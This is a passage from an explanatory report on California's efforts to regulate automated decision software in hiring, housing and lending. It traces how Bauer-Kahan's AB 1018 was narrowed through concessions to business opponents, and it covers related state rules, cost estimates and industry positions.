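Enforcement in New York therefore depended on complaints from people who did not know they had anything to complain about, which is the problem Bauer-Kahan's allies see in civil rights law. AB 1018 would have improved on New York's law by covering software that merely assisted a decision, setting much higher fines, and letting the Attorney General demand a company's tests without waiting for a complaint. But someone would still have had to find the companies that sent no notices and ran no tests. New York's experience suggests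 that few companies would have complied unless the state paid people to look for violations.

### What California requires now

California's regulators have filled some of the gaps without her bills. The Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to automated systems in employment. They require employers to keep related records for four years, and they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. The regulations give employers a reason to test for bias, but they don't require employers to do so or to tell applicants about the software.

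The state privacy agency's regulations will require more notice. From 1 January 2027, businesses above a certain size must tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, loans and some other matters. People can also ask how the technology reached its result. The furniture chain would have to comply if it is large enough, because its software rejects applicants without a human looking at their CVs. If it does comply, Bauer-Kahan's claim that the software's role is hidden will no longer hold for this applicant.

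The privacy rules leave out many other people. The rules apply only when the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it, so a chain whose recruiter properly reviewed each score would be exempt. Much of the data banks hold falls outside the state's privacy law. The right to opt out has broad exceptions, including one for hiring tools that work as intended and don't discriminate. Businesses must assess privacy risks, but the rules don't require them to compare results by race or sex.

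The No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, protects people at a later stage. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, it bans discipline and dismissal by software alone and requires employers who rely mainly on software for these decisions to notify the employee afterwards and, on request, describe the data they used. It also forbids employers from using software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them. The act could help a warehouse supervisor whom software rated as unproductive, but it does not require anyone to test that software for bias.

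Bauer-Kahan did get one related bill into law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It regulates AI auditors. The state must set up a public register of them by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence, and they must report what they could not examine. A companion law, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

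AB 1405 partly addresses the Chamber's complaint that auditors have no standards to meet, but it does not require any company to have an audit, and it contains no test for discrimination. Other laws have to create the duty to be audited. One from the same session now requires child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. No such law covers the furniture chain's CV software, so the chain can keep using it without an outside audit after the register opens.

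## How does she answer the claim that the bills would stifle innovation?

Bauer-Kahan has publicly answered that California can regulate automated decisions and keep its technology industry, and that people need rules before they can trust the technology. She also responded by amending her bills. Between July 2025 and August 2026, she gave AB 1018's opponents much of what they had asked for and dropped the bias testing on which her own case depended, but nearly all of them still opposed the bill.

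### The opponents' argument

The fullest version of this claim is the June 2025 letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, which concerns the text of 1 May 2025, before her main concessions. The bill covered software that assists or "facilitates" a decision, and the coalition said this could include a job site's search box, an appointment calendar or a system that routes callers to the right department of a medical centre. Any such tool could then require testing, notices and appeals. The coalition also argued that a small company would have to run a second process for people who opted out, and might give up the software instead. The company's managers would then go back to making decisions themselves, with whatever prejudices they have. On this argument, the bill would increase bias and leave small companies further behind large ones.

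Some of the coalition's examples are weak. For instance, it listed climate models that suggest ways to cut emissions, but the bill applied only to decisions that materially affect a person's access to, or terms for, things such as work or health care. The calendar and the call router are stronger examples because they can affect how soon someone sees a doctor.

The coalition also feared the fines. A court could impose up to $25,000 per violation even if nobody had suffered harm, and the bill did not say whether one faulty notice sent to many people was one violation or many. Suppose the furniture chain, with 50 applicants a week, used the same faulty notice for a year:

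- Counted as one violation: up to $25,000
- Counted once per applicant: 50 × 52 × $25,000 = up to $65 million

A court could have set a much lower penalty, but a small company's lawyer could not have ruled out one that would ruin the company. The coalition pointed out that California's main privacy law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional.

The coalition did not estimate how many companies would abandon their software. The best outside support for its prediction came from Colorado's AI task force, which warned in February 2025 that a similar law could overwhelm smaller employers. That warning was also a forecast, because Colorado's law had not yet taken effect.

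### What public bodies expected to pay

AB 1018 covered government as well as business. In August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee published cost estimates for the 17 July version, and CalMatters reproduces them on its page for the bill. Most of the estimates came from public bodies that would have had to comply. Later amendments removed much of what the estimates covered.

| Who would pay | Estimate, August 2025 | What later amendments changed |
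|---|---|---|
| University of California Health | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year | Exempted health providers from most duties, but not for hiring or financial assistance |
| Judicial Council, for the courts | Hundreds of millions a year | Removed decisions on pretrial release and sentencing |
| State Water Board | Millions a year | Excluded spreadsheets, then state agencies |
| State Controller | $1.4 million in each of the first two years, then $761,000 | Removed state agencies |
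| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year | Removed impact assessments and audits, but kept notices and appeals |

University of California Health, which runs the university's hospitals, attributed its costs to audits, administration, staff training and changes to its systems. The committee's analysis does not break down the total. The university opposed the bill, as did the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The council worried mainly that courts would lose the tools judges use to assess defendants before trial, because the developers, some of them nonprofits and universities, would not bother to comply.

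Some cost estimates were too high even for the version of the bill they described. The committee's total for state agencies, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, included the cost of letting people opt out, although the July version no longer gave them that right. The Water Board assumed that the bill might cover Excel workbooks. Senators who read the Senate's August 2026 analyses in the last week of the session saw all the 2025 figures unchanged, although the bill no longer required impact assessments or audits.

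LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reports that Bauer-Kahan said in August 2025 she was surprised by estimates that state agencies would need hundreds of millions of dollars to regulate high-risk automated systems, because CalMatters had found that the state made little use of them. In May, the California Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used such a system, so agencies seemed very unlikely to need that much money.

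Her reply exposes a contradiction, but it doesn't show that the costs were small. The department's survey did not cover counties, which expected some of the largest costs. The survey's finding is also hard to believe. The state prison system told the committee that it used nothing it considered an automated decision system, and then listed COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, among its tools.

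### Leadership and trust

Bauer-Kahan made her most direct case on 29 April 2025, when she presented AB 1018 to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. "Thirty-two of the top fifty AI companies are based in California," she said, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Bills Advance in Committee Hearings*. She concluded that the state had a responsibility and an opportunity to make technology work "for—not against—everyday people".

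The figure, for which the press release names no source, supports her claim that California's rules matter, but it does not show that the rules would be harmless. An opponent could use it to argue that California has more to lose than any other state. She could have replied more effectively that the duties in AB 1018 depended on what a system was used for, not where its developer was based. A company that moved to Texas would still have had to meet them if it sold to Californian employers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained about this reach, saying that the bill would impose costs well beyond the state's borders.

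Her other argument is about trust. In her statement in the Senate's analyses of AB 1018, she calls for steps to ensure that the technology "is used responsibly and can be trusted". Senate Judiciary Committee staff developed the point in July 2025, arguing that people are more willing to accept a system if someone independent has checked it, and that a common minimum standard stops companies from undercutting their rivals by spending less on safety. This is plausible, though the staff cited no evidence that such rules had increased the use of any technology. The argument also depends on the independent check, which Bauer-Kahan later removed.

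When Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025, her office said the bill would provide "regulatory certainty that supports responsible innovation". Companies do benefit from knowing what the law requires. But the bill did not specify how to count violations, and because it did not ban local rules, companies could still have faced different standards across California.

### Workday and Microsoft

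Two large technology companies, Workday and Microsoft, supported AB 2930 in 2024, so the industry was not united against Bauer-Kahan. Workday, whose hiring software was already the subject of Derek Mobley's lawsuit, had also backed the bill's predecessor, AB 331, on which Microsoft had taken no position. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024), a Politico report, quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that Microsoft's support "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition". She took it as an admission by a major company that it could comply.

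She expected the remaining opponents to include the people who had called her the year before to ask, "Why don't you just exempt my industry?" The remark suggests that some companies objected more to being regulated themselves than to regulation in general. It is not an answer to companies with a specific complaint, such as the lenders that already sent rejected borrowers a notice under federal law.

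Microsoft's support is good evidence that a very large company could tolerate AB 2930, but weak evidence about small companies, which were the Chamber's main concern. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Workday had also helped to shape the bill, which resembled a draft the company had promoted in several states. A Workday vice president said the company was "pleased to have contributed". Critics of these bills feared that companies would avoid the rules by denying that software was the "controlling factor" in a decision, and that nobody independent would check compliance.

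AB 1018 addressed both criticisms by covering software that only assisted a decision and requiring outside audits. The Senate's analysis of 30 August 2026 lists neither Workday nor Microsoft among the bill's supporters or opponents, so their support for the milder bill cannot be counted as support for this stricter one.

### Early concessions

Bauer-Kahan began making concessions between her first bill and her second. AB 331 would have let individuals sue, which a coalition of business groups had called "highly problematic and chilling". As introduced, AB 2930 let only public lawyers sue. It also dropped a requirement that companies fixing a violation guarantee there would be no more, and the coalition had also asked for this change. The introduced bill exempted deployers with fewer than 25 employees from testing unless their tool affected at least 1,000 people a year. By June 2024 the limit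 had risen to 55 employees.

The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed AB 2930 the most, limiting it to private deployers and to employment. This removed the objections of landlords, lenders, hospitals and public agencies, because the bill no longer covered them. The narrowed bill would not have helped a person refused a flat or a mortgage, and Bauer-Kahan chose to start again the next year with the wider scope.

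She made her first large concessions on AB 1018 in July 2025, when she gave up opt-outs and deployers' audits and put off developers' audits until 2030. She also limited testing to once a year. The Chamber's coalition had complained that having to test after every adjustment would discourage companies from updating their software. The annual limit addressed that complaint, but it would have let a developer make a major change in February and not test it until the following January.

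The amendments of 5 September 2025 limited the bill to systems that "profile" a person, meaning they use someone's personal information to produce a score, classification or recommendation about them. This excluded the climate model and software that tells a business whether it is ready to expand. The amendments also excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, unless someone intended or advertised it for consequential decisions. A recruiter who pasted CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for the best five might therefore have argued that the bill did not apply.

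Under other changes made that day, employers and landlords who bought a system would have received only a high-level summary of the developer's bias tests, instead of the results that earlier versions had promised. Courts would also have been able to consider the seriousness of the violation and the company's wealth when setting a fine, which partly addressed the fear of ruinous penalties.

### Why she paused the bill

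A week later she put AB 1018 off until 2026. By then more than 70 organisations opposed it, and LAist describes the campaign against it as intense. TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, claimed in video advertisements that the bill would stifle job growth. Hospitals and the Judicial Council urged senators to vote no. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to defeat it that week than she had seen for any other AI bill.

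Gordon nevertheless thought that AB 1018 could have passed, and said its backers paused it to work with Governor Newsom. This fits Bauer-Kahan's own explanation. Winning the Senate would have achieved little if Newsom had vetoed the bill, and waiting set her back less in 2025 than it would have a year later, because the bill could carry over. Neither woman explained what Newsom wanted changed. The lobbying and the talks with the governor are largely compatible explanations, since a governor hears from the same companies as the senators do.

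### The August 2026 text

The version that returned on 21 August 2026 no longer required impact assessments or audits. Several of the deployer's remaining duties applied only after an adverse outcome, so an employer would not have had to offer an appeal to the people it hired. The list of consequential decisions lost utilities, criminal justice, legal services and elections, among others, but kept jobs, housing and lending. A week later, further amendments removed state agencies and made the Attorney General the only enforcer.

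By then Bauer-Kahan had met many of the demands in the Chamber's letter of June 2025.

| What the Chamber's coalition wanted | AB 1018 on 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer | Exempted those with 25 or fewer from corrections and appeals only |
| Cover only software that replaces human decisions | Still covered software that assists them, if it profiles a person |
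| Delete opt-outs, notices and appeals | No opt-out; shorter notices; appeals only after an adverse outcome |
| Let companies assess themselves instead of paying auditors | Required neither assessments nor audits |
| Make the Attorney General the only enforcer | Yes |
| Allow at least 60 days to fix violations | 60 days, until 2030, but not for knowing or repeated violations |
| Keep records for one year, not ten | Five years after use of the system ends |
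| Stop cities and counties making their own rules | No |

She gave up more on testing than the coalition had demanded. Requiring companies to test their own software would have met the coalition's request for self-assessment and kept a written record of bias. The Senate's analyses don't identify who wanted the assessments removed altogether.

The loss of the evaluation requirement also affects her main argument. Her statement in the 2025 analyses includes a sentence about developers having to evaluate their systems by January 2027. The August 2026 analyses omit that sentence but keep the rest of the statement, about biased data and flawed design, although the bill no longer required anyone to look for either. The analysis of 30 August also quotes an outdated claim from her allies' letter, that AB 1018 would help to ensure that companies were "testing for discriminatory outcomes".

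The woman the furniture chain rejected would have gained little from this text. The chain could have told her about the software through a general notice on its website. A deployer normally had 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the software's role in it, but the bill exempted the sorting of CVs by "bona fide occupational qualifications", a phrase it did not define. If that meant ordinary job requirements, the chain could have argued that it did not owe her this second notice. She could still have corrected her data and appealed, if she knew she could. Under the final wording, even people who received the second notice had to ask for an explanation of those rights. The bill also would not have required any developer or employer to find out that women were passing at 0.6 times the rate of men.

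### Why the opponents stayed

The concessions won over few opponents. Between 22 and 30 August, the California Bankers Association, the trade group California Life Sciences and the payments company Fiserv left the Senate's list of opponents, but Contra Costa and Ventura counties and the state's Department of Insurance joined it. The counties had a clear reason to object, because the last amendments exempted state agencies from the bill but not local ones.

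Her allies' support may have weakened too. The 24 August analysis listed SEIU California as a co-sponsor, but the 30 August analysis listed it only as a supporter. Amendments made between those dates removed the Labor Commissioner's power to enforce the bill in employment cases, but the analysis doesn't explain why SEIU California's role changed.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the late amendments "a small step in the right direction". It objected that companies would still have to identify which of their systems the bill covered, set up notices and appeals, and train staff. These costs were real, though much smaller than before. The group also complained that the bill did not define "natural person", the ordinary legal term for a human being.

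The Orange County group's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (OCBC, 2026) opposes even the narrowed bill because it would still create a separate set of Californian duties and liabilities, on top of federal law and the laws of other states. Bauer-Kahan could not have met that objection by amending the bill, since any state law on automated decisions would add its own duties and liabilities.
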